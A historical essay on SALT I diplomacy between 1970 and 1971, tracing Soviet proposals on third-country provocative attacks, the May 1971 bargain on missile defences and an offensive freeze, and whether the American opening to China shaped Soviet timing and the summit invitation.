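Dobrynin had described a limit on missile defences alongside a political agreement about third countries. Lord merged the two in the summary, so that each side would apparently keep a missile defence for use against third countries. That was close to the stated purpose of Safeguard's second phase, which may be why Nixon found it significant, though he did not explain his note.

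The longer record therefore gives little support to the idea that the Soviets offered in June 1970 to permit missile defences against China. Dobrynin's word "protection" is vague enough to leave some doubt, but Nitze's impression of Soviet aims from the first round of SALT fits the separate reading better. According to a summary by Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff, Nitze expected the Soviets to aim for no missile defences at all, "with third country threats met by politico-strategic consultations". On this view, an understanding with the United States would replace interceptors.

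Nixon's note also shows how readily the White House assumed that Soviet diplomats meant China when they spoke of third countries, although Britain and France had nuclear weapons too. Dobrynin had not named China in this part of the conversation, though later that evening he asked whether the United States would try to improve relations with the Chinese. Kissinger said that the two governments would keep talking but that progress would not be rapid.

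### From Semenov's remarks to the note at the concert

The phrase "provocative attack" had reached the American delegation some weeks earlier. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, and Gerard Smith led the American one. Smith (1970), in his *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, told Nixon on 6 May that he would soon present American views on the matter. In a telegram of 30 April he had summarised what Semenov wanted to discuss:

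- Organisational and technical measures, which each side would take alone or with the other, to guard against accidental and unauthorised launches.
- What to do if such a launch happened.
- Ways to reduce the chance that a provocative attack by a third party would start a war.

Semenov gave only one concrete example, a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. He apparently did not say how this would help. It is harder to tell who launched a missile from the sea than from a silo, so keeping the superpowers' submarines out of certain waters might have made a third country's missile easier to identify. Such a limit could also have moved American submarines away from Soviet targets, so an American reader could reasonably see a Soviet military advantage in it.

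The danger that a third country's attack might start a war between the superpowers depended on how quickly each would fire back. On 27 April Semenov had argued that early-warning systems might allow a government to launch its land-based missiles before enemy warheads reached the silos. A government that did this would have only minutes to decide whether an incoming missile was American, Soviet or Chinese, and whether anyone had meant to fire it. Lambert (1973), in *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT*, recorded the exchange that followed. On 12 May Smith asked whether the Soviets were suggesting that a government should launch on possibly fallible signals. He called this inconsistent with any real concern about accidents. Three days later Semenov answered that his remark had nothing to do with accidental, unauthorised or provocative launches. The Soviet delegation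 later told the Americans it considered the question closed.

The American government was already uneasy about such cooperation. Smith's delegation sent a draft of his statement to Washington on 8 May, and on 11 May Washington told the delegation to revise it to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems" to deal with accidental or unauthorised launches. The instruction came before Dobrynin's conversation on the *Sequoia*, and it applied even to accidents, the least political part of the Soviet proposal.

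At a concert shortly before 9 July, Semenov handed Smith a note that took the idea further. Kissinger raised it with Dobrynin on 9 July. By his own account in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said the note came close to proposing "a form of alliance" in which the two superpowers would oppose any country guilty of provocation. Kissinger disliked the proposal and was teasing the ambassador about it, but Dobrynin did not dispute the description. He said the delegation in Vienna had prepared the wording, and that he had had doubts about it himself because he feared people would read too much into it.

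In little more than two months, Semenov had moved from discussing how to prevent an accidental war to suggesting something that sounded like an alliance. Joint action against a third country would require the two governments to agree on who was guilty and what to do about it, whereas measures against accidents require each to control its own weapons and tell the other what is happening.

### What the Soviet side wanted, and why the Americans refused

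Soviet leaders may simply have feared that China would start a war in which they would have to fight the United States. Chinese missiles would be able to reach Soviet territory years before they could reach the American mainland, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border in 1969. A promise to consult in a crisis would have been useful, especially if both superpowers were about to give up nationwide missile defences.

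The Soviets may also have wanted the United States to consent to some future use of force against China, or at least to stay silent about it. Kissinger's paper of December 1969 suggested a similar motive for the talks as a whole. The border negotiations in Beijing had stalled, and fighting might become possible again in the spring. In that case, according to the paper, the Soviet government might see SALT as "a kind of reinsurance" against the American reaction if it punished China. A Soviet official had asked in August 1969 how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, so American officials had reason to wonder who would decide whether a Chinese act was provocative.

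Such a proposal could be useful to the Soviets even if the United States turned it down. According to the same paper, the Soviets had tried at Helsinki to impress on the Chinese that a Soviet-American understanding at China's expense was possible, and the Chinese had responded by reopening talks with the Americans in Warsaw. News of an offer to act jointly against provocative countries would have strengthened Chinese fears of collusion. But Semenov handed over his note in private, which would have made little sense as a way to frighten Beijing unless the Soviets expected it to leak.

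The published American records do not show which of these aims mattered most. Dobrynin's remark that the delegation had drafted the wording may mean that Soviet leaders had never decided exactly what they wanted. It may also have been a convenient way to disown a text that had been badly received.

Kissinger discussed the problem of accidental war with Dobrynin on 9 July. He said that the technical means of notification would probably cause no undue difficulty, but that the cooperative arrangements the Soviets were suggesting had larger political implications, because they would significantly change international relations as they had developed since the Second World War. He did not mention China in this part of the conversation, but his staff did connect the two subjects. The State Department's index to its SALT documents lists a July memorandum by Laurence Lynn and Sonnenfeldt, and another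 by Lynn alone, under both China and provocative attacks.

The refusal also fitted a decision Nixon had made seven months earlier. Under Johnson, the State Department had regularly given Dobrynin detailed records of American talks with Chinese diplomats in Warsaw, hoping to calm Soviet suspicions. In December 1969 Smith and Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador in Moscow, proposed telling Dobrynin in advance that those talks were about to resume. Secretary of State Rogers and Kissinger opposed the idea. Nixon agreed with them and, as *Foreign Relations of the United States* documents, ordered that "under no circumstances" should anyone inform Dobrynin of the talks or their content. If he asked, officials were to answer nonchalantly.

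The United States would not tell the Soviets what it was saying to the Chinese, so it was unlikely to promise joint action against China. Such an agreement would have ended its freedom to deal with China separately and, if it had become known, would have confirmed Chinese leaders' suspicions. British and French leaders might have asked whether the words "third country" applied to them. Nixon and Kissinger could have found these disadvantages too great even without a finished plan for an opening to Beijing.

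### The agreements of 1971 and 1973

The two governments kept the technical part of the Soviet proposal. On 30 September 1971 they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to nuclear war. Each also promised to warn the other if its radars detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory towards the other.

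The agreement covered some of what Semenov had raised in April 1970, because a Chinese missile could have counted as an unidentified object and a Chinese explosion as an unexplained incident. But it required the two sides to inform each other and avoid being misunderstood. They did not promise to prevent an attack by a third country or to punish the attacker.

On the same day, the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow that they had set up in 1963. It had previously relied on cable and radio. This too would have helped in a crisis caused by a third country, because leaders could quickly ask each other whose missile it was.

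The political part came back later in a weaker form. On 7 September 1972, Dobrynin gave Kissinger a message from the Soviet leaders to Nixon. The State Department's *Post-Moscow Summit Discussions and Issues, June–August 1972*, shows that the White House kept it in a file labelled "Nuclear Understanding". On 22 June 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Its fourth article required the two countries to consult urgently if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. They also had to consult if a dispute between other countries threatened to draw either the United States or the Soviet Union into a nuclear war.

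This comes close to the "politico-strategic consultations" that Nitze had expected in 1969, but is far from the alliance that Kissinger thought he saw in Semenov's note. The parties promised not to threaten or use force against each other, each other's allies or other countries where this might endanger peace. That wording would have covered a Soviet attack on China as well as a Chinese provocation. They also preserved their right of self-defence and their obligations to allies. The 1973 agreement came more than a year after SALT I, so Soviet leaders had not made whatever they hoped to gain from it a condition of signing SALT I.

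### Whether the refusal cost time

Dobrynin's conversation with Kissinger on 9 July 1970 is the best evidence on this point. When Kissinger complained about Semenov's note, Dobrynin said that if the Americans wanted an agreement without that clause, it "would not become a sticking point". Later in the conversation he repeated that his government was prepared to drop any offending clauses and that these were not matters of principle.

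Kissinger and Dobrynin disagreed about the scope of the agreement. Kissinger said that Nixon would not separate limits on missile defences from limits on offensive weapons. The Soviets had recently started work on new groups of SS-9 and SS-11 missiles, he said, and if the United States limited only its defences, its land-based missiles might be exposed to a first strike. Dobrynin doubted that they could reach an agreement on these terms and asked why they should not settle for a partial one. When he repeated that he could give up the clauses on accidental war, Kissinger said this "was not the issue".

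Dobrynin was bargaining and might have been playing down something his superiors valued. In the same conversation he called an agreement on provocative attack the major political fact for the Soviet Union. So he was offering to give up wording, but it is less clear that he was willing to drop the subject. Soviet leaders might conceivably have accepted limits on their offensive missiles sooner in return for a real commitment about China.

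Kissinger in effect tested this possibility. He told Dobrynin that a matter of such political importance did not belong in SALT and that the two governments should handle it at a higher level. He then returned to a procedure he had suggested in April for reaching an understanding on fundamental issues. That month he had also spoken of a summit at which Nixon and Kosygin might break a deadlock in the talks. If Soviet leaders had been ready to make major concessions for joint action against China, this was an opportunity to say so. Dobrynin evaded the suggestion, said he had thought the American invasion of Cambodia that spring had ended it, and offered to discuss the Middle East.

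The timing of the talks supports the same conclusion. The Soviets wanted the negotiators to adjourn until 1 November, while the Americans preferred to resume in mid-September. Dobrynin insisted that his government was not trying to slow the talks down. He said that important officials would be on holiday in August and could not carry out a systematic review until September, which was a believable explanation. The scope of the agreement was still in dispute in December, when Soviet negotiators formally proposed a treaty on missile defences alone. The accidents agreement then went ahead separately and was signed four months after the joint announcement of the main bargain in May 1971.

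The American refusal to join the Soviet Union against provocative third countries therefore probably delayed SALT little, if at all, but the refusal to sign a separate treaty on missile defences may have delayed it considerably. On 9 July 1970 Dobrynin thought that the two governments could reach an agreement that year or in early 1971, and a Soviet memorandum had said that they could settle missile defences "without difficulty". They signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. If the Soviet forecast was realistic, the American insistence on including offensive missiles delayed a treaty by more than a year. Kissinger insisted on this because the Soviet missile force was growing.

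## The May 1971 agreement, reached before the opening to China was public

The United States and the Soviet Union announced the main bargain of SALT I on 20 May 1971. Nixon did not announce his trip to China until 15 July, so that announcement cannot have caused the bargain. Soviet leaders might have settled because they expected an opening to China, but they accepted the outline of the bargain in February, two months before a table-tennis team's visit gave the first clear public sign of a thaw between Washington and Beijing.

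### The deadlock of late 1970

In December 1970 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty on missile defences first and limits on offensive weapons later, which would have allowed it to go on building missiles. Nixon and Kissinger would also have lost Safeguard as a bargaining chip for halting that build-up.

Nixon and Kissinger were also short of time. Congress might refuse to pay for Safeguard, which would then be worth little in a negotiation. Garrity and Mahan describe a White House under pressure to reach some kind of arms agreement as opposition to the Vietnam War grew. Some officials would have accepted the Soviet proposal, and others wanted to ban missiles with several separately aimed warheads, an idea Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected. The disagreements had leaked to the press.

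The Soviets were impatient too. Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador*, summarised some of Dobrynin's reports to Moscow, which the American and Russian foreign ministries had just published alongside Kissinger's records. At a lunch on 22 December, Dobrynin told Kissinger that he and the Soviet leadership felt their many talks were getting nowhere. Dobrynin reported that Kissinger became "noticeably agitated". The two men agreed to try new positions in January.

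Kissinger worked out his plan in California in the first week of January. In a passage from his memoirs quoted in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, William Hyland of Kissinger's staff recalled that Kissinger meant to settle the dispute over Berlin and seek a breakthrough in SALT "while signaling strongly to China that Washington was ready for a significant move". If Hyland remembered correctly, China was part of the American plan from the start, but this does not show whether it was part of the Soviet calculation.

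### From the January offer to the May announcement

Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy on 9 January and offered a treaty on missile defences, together with a halt to new ICBMs while talks on offensive limits continued. He wanted to settle the basic issues in February. Nixon and Kosygin could then exchange letters or make public statements, and the delegations in Vienna would work out the details.

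The meeting lasted almost two hours and also dealt with Berlin, the Middle East and Vietnam. In the record the State Department published, Kissinger did not mention China. Dobrynin reported that Kissinger had argued for haste, telling him that the presidential election would take up 1972, so "all that realistically remains is just 1971". Kissinger left this argument out of his own version.

Dobrynin asked urgently for another meeting, and on 23 January he said his government would quite possibly accept. Kissinger called this perhaps their most significant conversation so far, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. On 4 and 10 February Dobrynin confirmed that the Politburo agreed in principle to combine a treaty on defences with a freeze on some offensive weapons, although it still preferred a treaty on defences alone. The 10 February meeting was a dinner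 at the Soviet embassy, two days after South Vietnamese troops had invaded Laos with American air support, but Kissinger found Dobrynin extremely cordial, according to the Office's *Editorial Note* on the dinner.

Kissinger expected to finish quickly, but Dobrynin spent much of the next two months in Moscow and blamed the delay on the coming party congress. In a note that spring, published by the Office of the Historian, the Soviets said that a freeze was acceptable in principle but that "details will be discussed after an agreement on ABM systems limitation has been reached". The United States would thus have had to agree to limits on its missile defences before it knew what it was getting in return. Kissinger wrote an alternative in the margin, under which the two sides would conclude both subjects simultaneously.

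In late April Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets had accepted the basic terms. At a dinner in Vienna on 4 May, Semenov read Smith a statement that combined restraint on ICBMs with a treaty on defences, and he elaborated on it for five hours during a boat trip on 9 May. Because the Channel was secret, Smith knew nothing of Kissinger's offer and reported the statement as a new Soviet proposal.

Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain that the Soviets were answering the president's private offer through a subordinate, Semenov. According to the transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the May exchanges, Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make such a proposal and that Moscow had not yet approved its answer. Whatever Kissinger had told Nixon in April, the Soviet government had apparently still not approved a text nine days before the announcement.

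Dobrynin delivered the Soviet text of the leaders' letter the next day. Kissinger wanted to strengthen its wording on simultaneous agreements, but Dobrynin said that referring it to Moscow again would take two weeks. They settled on a side statement saying that the two sides would conclude the agreements together. On 13 May Dobrynin said that for the first time in his nine years in the job, the whole Soviet government was working on each sentence. As late as the morning of 18 May, Kissinger was unsure whether the announcement would go ahead.

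### What each side gave up

| Subject | Soviet position | American position | Result on 20 May 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of agreements | Missile defences first, offensive weapons later | Both together | Both together, but the order of negotiation remained in dispute |
| Land-based missiles | Limits could wait | Stop new construction | A temporary freeze, with no agreed starting date |
| Submarine missiles | Freeze ICBMs only | Keep the right to raise the subject | Unsettled |
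| Missile-defence sites | Capitals only | Keep several Safeguard sites | Number and location unsettled |
| American weapons based within reach of Soviet territory | Count them | Leave them out | Left out for the time being |

The Americans gave up on a single agreement covering all strategic forces. They would accept a permanent treaty on defences in return for a temporary freeze on offensive missiles, with lasting limits to follow. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, apparently pointed out on the morning of the announcement that the leaders' letters promised a "treaty" on defences but only an "agreement" on offensive weapons, which seemed to favour the Soviets.

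Soviet leaders gave up their separate treaty and accepted that they could not start building new ICBMs. They also stopped demanding that the talks cover American weapons stationed near their territory, mainly aircraft. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* says both changes were easier to accept because the freeze was limited and temporary. In the text of 12 May the Soviets also dropped a clause that would have confined missile defences to the two capitals. That clause would have forced the United States to tear down a site under construction at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

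The size of this concession depends on which earlier Soviet position it is compared with. Kissinger told reporters that the Soviets had accepted the principle of linking offensive and defensive limits, and he had to discourage some reporters from writing that the Soviets had made all the concessions. Smith objected to this description. In his memoirs, which Garrity and Mahan quote, he wrote that the Soviets had insisted on the link from the beginning and had only partly abandoned it in late 1970. On this view, they returned in February to a principle they had held until a few months earlier. The freeze was a real concession, but its value depended on when it began. At the rate the Soviet ICBM force had been growing, each month's delay would have allowed about 17 more missiles.

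The public statement did not mention submarines. On 9 January Kissinger had said only that submarines might need some special provision. When Dobrynin asked how limits on them would work, Kissinger answered that he had no specific proposal and had mentioned them in case the Americans wanted to raise the subject later. When Smith learned of the bargain on 19 May, he pointed out that the freeze seemed to cover only ICBMs.

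Accounts differ about what Kissinger had conceded. Burr wrote that Kissinger had initially committed himself to leaving submarine missiles out of the freeze. According to the National Security Council staff paper, he had signalled that American proposals would probably include them, while the Soviets emphasised ICBMs. That paper came from Kissinger's own staff, who had a reason to present him favourably. On the evidence of the January meeting alone, he had promised neither to include submarine missiles nor to exclude them, and a Soviet official could reasonably have concluded that submarines were a minor matter.

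This vagueness may have arisen partly because Kissinger was negotiating without the government's experts. In a telegram of 14 February, Dobrynin reported that Kissinger was visibly nervous about discussing details, in case he was "caught flat-footed". Kissinger remembered it differently in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, written for the joint publication of the two sides' records, where he said that committee studies had left him "well-armed for the numbers game". Dobrynin's telegram is the better evidence because he wrote it at the time, for superiors who needed to know how far they could push.

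The agreement on the order of negotiation broke down within days. In Vienna the Soviet delegation said it would discuss the freeze only after the two sides had fully negotiated the treaty on defences, though they could conclude both together. Kissinger saw this as an attempt to separate the freeze from the treaty again. He told Nixon on 27 May that he had pressed Dobrynin hard and instructed Kenneth Rush, the American ambassador in West Germany, to slow the Berlin talks. When SALT resumed in Helsinki on 8 July, the two governments were still arguing about the order of negotiation, the starting date of the freeze and whether it would cover submarines.

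### What Soviet leaders could see of the opening to China

A defender of the standard claim can reply that the Soviets were already worried before July. Gromyko's instructions to his embassies in June 1969 show that they had feared an understanding between the United States and China since that year. Dobrynin's reports add some evidence. In February 1969 Kissinger told him that the United States was still interested in talks with the Chinese, out of a "natural desire" for better relations. On 13 March, eleven days after the first battle on the Ussuri, Dobrynin reported that the Americans were reinforcing containment of the Soviet Union with pressure from West Germany and NATO on one side and China on the other. That October he read Nixon a complaint from the Soviet leadership about American policy on several subjects, including China.

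This fear was therefore nearly two years old when Kissinger made his offer. It may have made Soviet leaders more receptive, but it had not stopped them from proposing a separate treaty on defences in December 1970. It could explain the change between December and February only if China had become more threatening in those weeks or the Soviets had learned something new.

| Date | Event | Could Soviet leaders see it? |
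|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Nixon eases rules on travel to China and on buying Chinese goods | Yes |
| January 1970 | American and Chinese diplomats resume talks in Warsaw | Yes, but not what the diplomats said |
| September 1970 to July 1971 | Washington and Beijing exchange secret messages, some through Pakistan | Not openly |
| **4–10 February 1971** | **The Politburo's agreement in principle reaches Kissinger** | |
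| April 1971 | The American table-tennis team visits China; the United States further eases travel and trade | Yes |
| **12–19 May 1971** | **The two sides settle the text of the bargain** | |

The only new contacts between the United States and China in the winter of 1970–71 that could have mattered much were secret, though Soviet intelligence might have learned of them. Burr's summaries of Dobrynin's reports contain no sign that Dobrynin knew, but they cover only some of his reports, and the KGB would have reported separately. Burr also wrote that the disclosure of Kissinger's trip in July left the Soviets more worried than ever. If they had already known in February how far the exchange had gone, the news should have alarmed them less.

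The first major public signal came on 5 April, when, according to Cauffman, writing for the Nixon Foundation, China invited the American table-tennis team to visit after a tournament in Japan. Fifteen players and officials went to Beijing with three American reporters. Time's *The Ping Heard Round the World* recounts that Zhou received them in the Great Hall of the People and told them they had opened a new page in relations between the two peoples. The visitors were the first group of Americans to visit China in nearly a quarter of a century.

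Soviet leaders certainly noticed the visit. On 21 April the weekly *New Times* published the first Soviet commentary on it, which accused China's leaders of dreaming of an armed clash between the Soviet Union and the United States. It said the Maoists easily betrayed their friends and quickly came to terms with former enemies. But the magazine called the American relaxation of travel and trade rules "minor steps", according to the Reuters report in The Press' *Table Tennis* (1971). A Soviet magazine was unlikely to admit alarm, so its calm tone is weak evidence of what the Politburo thought.

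By the time of the visit, the Soviets had accepted in principle that a treaty on defences would come with some kind of freeze. The visit could have affected only what they settled afterwards: the clause on capitals, the assurance that the two sides would conclude both agreements together, and the decision to go ahead in May. These were useful gains for the Americans, but smaller than the freeze.

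Even for these, the dates are not clear evidence that China was the cause. The invitation arrived during the party congress that, by Dobrynin's account, was holding up the Soviet reply. Two junior members of Semenov's delegation did show some urgency on 6 May, when they took an American colleague aside and stressed the importance of reaching a first agreement that year. They may have been worried about China, but they may equally have been responding to Kissinger's warning in January that little would be possible in 1972.

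The table-tennis visit does not seem to have badly frightened Soviet leaders, because they became no easier to deal with on the points still in dispute. They refused to change the wording of the letter on 12 May and returned to their preferred order of negotiation before the end of the month.

### What Washington believed and what Dobrynin reported

Nixon and Kissinger believed that China was helping them, but the White House recordings in which they discuss it date mostly from April and May, after the Soviet agreement in principle. On 6 April Nixon remarked that trouble with China inclined civilian Soviet leaders toward détente, and on 20 April, just after the table-tennis visit, Kissinger talked about whipsawing the two Communist powers. These conversations show how the two men interpreted a decision the Soviets had already partly made.

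They also worried about the opposite effect, and on 14 April they discussed leaving the Soviets a way out. On 13 May they discussed telling the Chinese about the coming announcement and assuring them that it was not aimed at Beijing. Kissinger also warned Nixon against promising a wider settlement with the Soviet Union in his televised remarks, because other governments might suspect the two superpowers of arranging world affairs at other countries' expense. The White House was using China to advance SALT while also trying to keep SALT from damaging its approach to China.

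On Berlin, by contrast, the American and Soviet evidence agrees. Kissinger assumed that the Soviets wanted an agreement on the city badly enough to give him leverage in SALT, and he was ready to hold up the Berlin talks even if this brought down Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor. In his telegram of 14 February, four days after he had confirmed the Politburo's agreement in principle, Dobrynin also treated Berlin as a higher Soviet priority than SALT. He thought that Nixon most wanted a summit with a SALT agreement in hand, and he advised his government on how to use this to get what it wanted on Berlin. Soviet leaders therefore had a reason to make concessions on SALT that did not depend on China. Burr's summary of the telegram does not mention China.

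Kissinger later noticed the same gap in the Soviet records as a whole. In his foreword he wrote that Dobrynin's reports for 1969–71 mentioned conversations about China less often than his own did, and with little of the insistent worry he had recorded for Nixon. He suggested that Dobrynin might have reported on China through a separate channel. That is possible, and records of the Politburo's discussions would be better evidence than an ambassador's telegrams. But Kissinger was also writing for a president who wanted to hear that the approach to China was working, and he may have made more of Dobrynin's remarks than Dobrynin intended.

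Kissinger's foreword is a recollection written more than thirty years later, and he had good reason to credit his own China policy. Even so, he wrote that it was his secret trip in July 1971, after the May agreement, that "enabled us to bring China into the diplomatic equation".

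## The summit date and the July 1971 announcement of Nixon's visit to China

Soviet diplomats had been putting off a summit for more than a year when Nixon announced, on 15 July 1971, that he would visit China. He received an invitation to Moscow 26 days later. This episode supports the standard claim better than any other in SALT I, but it is stronger evidence about the invitation than about the date. Ten days before the announcement, the Soviets had suggested meeting in November or December 1971, but the leaders did not meet until May 1972.

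### The Soviet price for a summit

Dobrynin hinted at a summit on 17 February 1969, at his first meeting with President Nixon. Nixon answered that a summit would depend on progress in the Middle East, Vietnam and arms control, according to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a classified history by State Department historians. When Dobrynin raised the idea again in January 1970, Kissinger discouraged him.

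That spring the two sides reversed roles, with the Americans seeking a summit and the Soviets stalling. Nixon's popularity fell sharply after he sent troops into Cambodia, and Kissinger later wrote that the president thought he could "paralyze" antiwar protesters with a dramatic move for peace. When Kissinger sounded out Dobrynin, Dobrynin kept bringing up the Middle East, SALT, Southeast Asia and a proposed conference on European security. Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would agree to a summit only in return for progress on these issues. In August 1970 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, suggested to the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov that they fix a date for Nixon to meet Kosygin, Brezhnev or both, according to the Office of the Historian's *198. Memorandum for the Record*.

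In October 1971 Nixon told congressional leaders that the Soviets had begun exploring a summit in April 1970 and that he had thought it too early, according to the meeting record the State Department published in *Soviet Union, October 1971–May 1972* (2006). But in July 1971 Kissinger had complained to Dobrynin that the Americans had been making overtures since April 1970. Kissinger is unlikely to have said this if it were false, because Dobrynin would have known. Soviet leaders could therefore offer Nixon a summit that he wanted, and he wanted it more as the 1972 election approached.

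The Soviets made an agreement on Berlin their main condition for a summit. West Berlin lay inside East Germany, and the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union were negotiating over Western access to it. Brandt had signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland, but the West German parliament would not ratify them without a Berlin agreement. In his foreword to the joint volume of documents, Kissinger called it a major Soviet miscalculation to delay the summit over Berlin, because the Americans could hold up the Berlin agreement in return. He noted that Dobrynin, in his memoirs, blamed Gromyko for the idea.

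Dobrynin described the difficulty in his telegram of 14 February 1971, which Burr summarised for the National Security Archive (2007). He wrote that Nixon could not obstruct the Berlin talks without endangering his summit, but would not hurry them either, because the prospect of an agreement gave him a "kind of guarantee of a summit". Each government therefore had a reason to wait for the other to deliver its half of the exchange first.

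### Asking for Moscow while planning Beijing

By May 1971 Nixon was arranging two summits. On 7 May Kissinger met Joseph Farland, the American ambassador to Pakistan, in Palm Springs to plan a secret first trip to China, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. Zhou Enlai had invited Nixon through Yahya Khan, the president of Pakistan, and Nixon accepted on 10 May in *Message from President Nixon to Zhou Enlai 5 10 71*.

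Ten days later the United States and the Soviet Union announced their main SALT bargain. The White House sent Zhou the text and promised not to conclude any agreement directed against China, according to *Recent Messages Between US and PRC*, a list the CIA has released. The Chinese suggested that Kissinger come between 15 and 20 June, but he settled on 9 to 11 July.

Meanwhile he pressed Dobrynin harder. On 8 June he complained that they had been talking about a summit for 14 months and demanded an answer by the end of the month. Dobrynin tried again to tie the meeting to Berlin but agreed to ask for instructions.

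Later in June, Kissinger told Nixon about another talk with Ambassador Dobrynin, in a recording that the Office of the Historian transcribed as *264. Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Kissinger had warned Dobrynin that the proposal would lapse if no answer came by the end of the following week. This alarmed Dobrynin, who had reported something different to Moscow because Kissinger had told him at Camp David that the only alternative to a September meeting between the leaders was the spring.

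Kissinger admitted to Nixon that Dobrynin was right, and he let the offer stand. He did not want to insist on a September summit when he might be about to "kick them in the teeth with the Chinese". So about three weeks before the announcement about China, Soviet leaders could already choose between September 1971 and the spring of 1972.

Kissinger also said that he had arranged for the Berlin talks to drag on through July and August. "It'll be strung out for your trip," Nixon replied. Neither man explained why, but presumably they wanted the Soviets still to need American help when they learned about China. Kissinger was beginning to think it might be better to visit Beijing that year and take a chance on Moscow the next. H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, saw an advantage in visiting Moscow in 1971 and having a firm date for Beijing in 1972. Nixon would have welcomed both.

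On 5 July, after Kissinger had left for Asia, the Soviets replied that the leaders could meet in November or December. Kissinger took this as a refusal, because he had told Dobrynin those months were highly inconvenient, and he was not even sure the Soviets were proposing to fix a date.

In *281. Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger blamed American politics for the reply. Newspapers had just published the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, and Congress was giving Nixon trouble. Kissinger thought this made the president look weak to the Soviets. But he told Haig that the reply also made his mission in Beijing easier, and that if Nixon still wanted to visit Moscow later, he could do so "in better psychological circumstances". In his memoirs, he added that the Americans could now hold the two summits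 in their preferred order.

### From the announcement to the invitation

Dobrynin sent his government an analysis two days after Nixon's broadcast. He expected the Americans and the Chinese to exaggerate their new relationship to put pressure on the Soviet Union. He advised the Soviet government to continue its existing policy toward the United States and give the Americans no reason to think that it would make concessions because of China.

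On 19 July Kissinger invited Dobrynin to lunch to see how he had taken the news of Nixon's planned visit to China. According to the Office of the Historian's *288. Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger found him "totally insecure" for the first time. Dobrynin insisted that his leaders wanted a summit, but said that September had not seemed possible and November had been the earliest date they could manage. He asked whether Nixon would come to Moscow before going to Beijing. Kissinger refused, saying the visits should follow the order in which they were announced.

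Dobrynin then asked whether the two governments could at least announce a Moscow meeting before Nixon went to China. As the lunch broke up, he said he wished he had been given some warning of the China trip, because it "might have affected our decision" about the summit. Kissinger consulted Nixon and telephoned Dobrynin at seven that evening to agree to the announcement, provided that the Americans had first fixed a date with the Chinese.

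In Kissinger's account of the lunch, Dobrynin asked for a briefing on the Beijing talks, but Dobrynin reported that Kissinger brought up China himself and was "impatiently waiting for me to ask many questions". An ambassador would not want his superiors to think he had panicked, and Kissinger was writing for a president who hoped the trip had shaken the Soviets, so the two men's descriptions of each other's mood are weak evidence. Dobrynin's request to reverse the order of the visits is much stronger evidence, because it was a definite proposal and Nixon had to approve part of the answer that same day.

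The White House told the Chinese about the lunch too. In a message that the CIA has released as *Attached You Will Find Two Enclosures*, it told Zhou that the Soviet ambassador had called on Kissinger to ask about the Beijing talks, but omitted that Kissinger had arranged the meeting. It also assured Zhou that Kissinger had told Dobrynin the Chinese seemed unconcerned about Soviet military pressure.

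Kissinger also told Dobrynin that the United States might agree separately to supply a foundry, worth up to $175 million, for a Soviet truck plant on the Kama River. He agreed to conclude the accidental war agreement separately as well, so that the two governments could show some progress. Rush had been struggling to delay the Berlin talks against the wishes of Brandt and his adviser Egon Bahr, who wanted to finish that week. That same day, Kissinger told Rush to proceed "with deliberate speed" but to leave a little margin, since the Soviets had not yet reacted to the news about China.

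On 29 July Dobrynin gave another explanation of the Soviet delay. He said that progress in the Berlin talks had made a good impression in Moscow. He regretted that the Beijing trip had intervened, because he was certain that his government would otherwise have invited Nixon within five days of a preliminary agreement on Berlin. Kissinger answered that the Soviets had spoiled their chance with constant small pressures, according to the Office of the Historian's *273. Editorial Note*.

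Brezhnev had by then become the dominant Soviet leader, and Dobrynin had advised the Americans to write to him instead of Kosygin. Nixon did so on 6 August but, on Kissinger's advice, did not mention a summit. Brezhnev's reply invited him to Moscow in the spring of 1972, and on the evening of 10 August Dobrynin confirmed to Kissinger that the summit would take place. The next morning Nixon, Kissinger and Haldeman chose 25 February for China and 22 May for Moscow, as Haldeman noted in a diary entry quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Between Beijing and Moscow*.

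In these weeks the Soviets changed their position mainly on the summit. On 5 July they had proposed two possible months for it, both of which the Americans had already ruled out. By 19 July they were asking to see Nixon as soon as possible, and by 10 August they had committed to a summit. Dobrynin said only that the SALT talks were going according to plan, although the delegations in Helsinki were still disputing the order of negotiation, and he offered no new concession on missiles at the lunch. The Soviets also did not try to please the Americans on every issue. By 10 August Kissinger's staff were preparing him to discuss a new Soviet treaty with India and a *Pravda* article on American policy toward China.

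### China or Berlin

The two governments announced the summit at noon Washington time on 12 October. They said that their leaders had agreed during the past year that a meeting would be desirable once lower-level negotiations had made enough progress, and that, given recent advances, it would take place in Moscow in late May 1972. Kissinger falsely told White House staff that Gromyko had brought the invitation and that it had come through the State Department. He and Nixon kept up the same pretence with Rogers.

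In private, Kissinger credited the opening to China with improving relations with Moscow. He told the staff that the Soviets had "thought they had us on the ropes" before 15 July and that relations had been at their best since, but he warned the staff not to boast. The White House wanted each Communist power to think that the Americans had an alternative, without feeling pressured.

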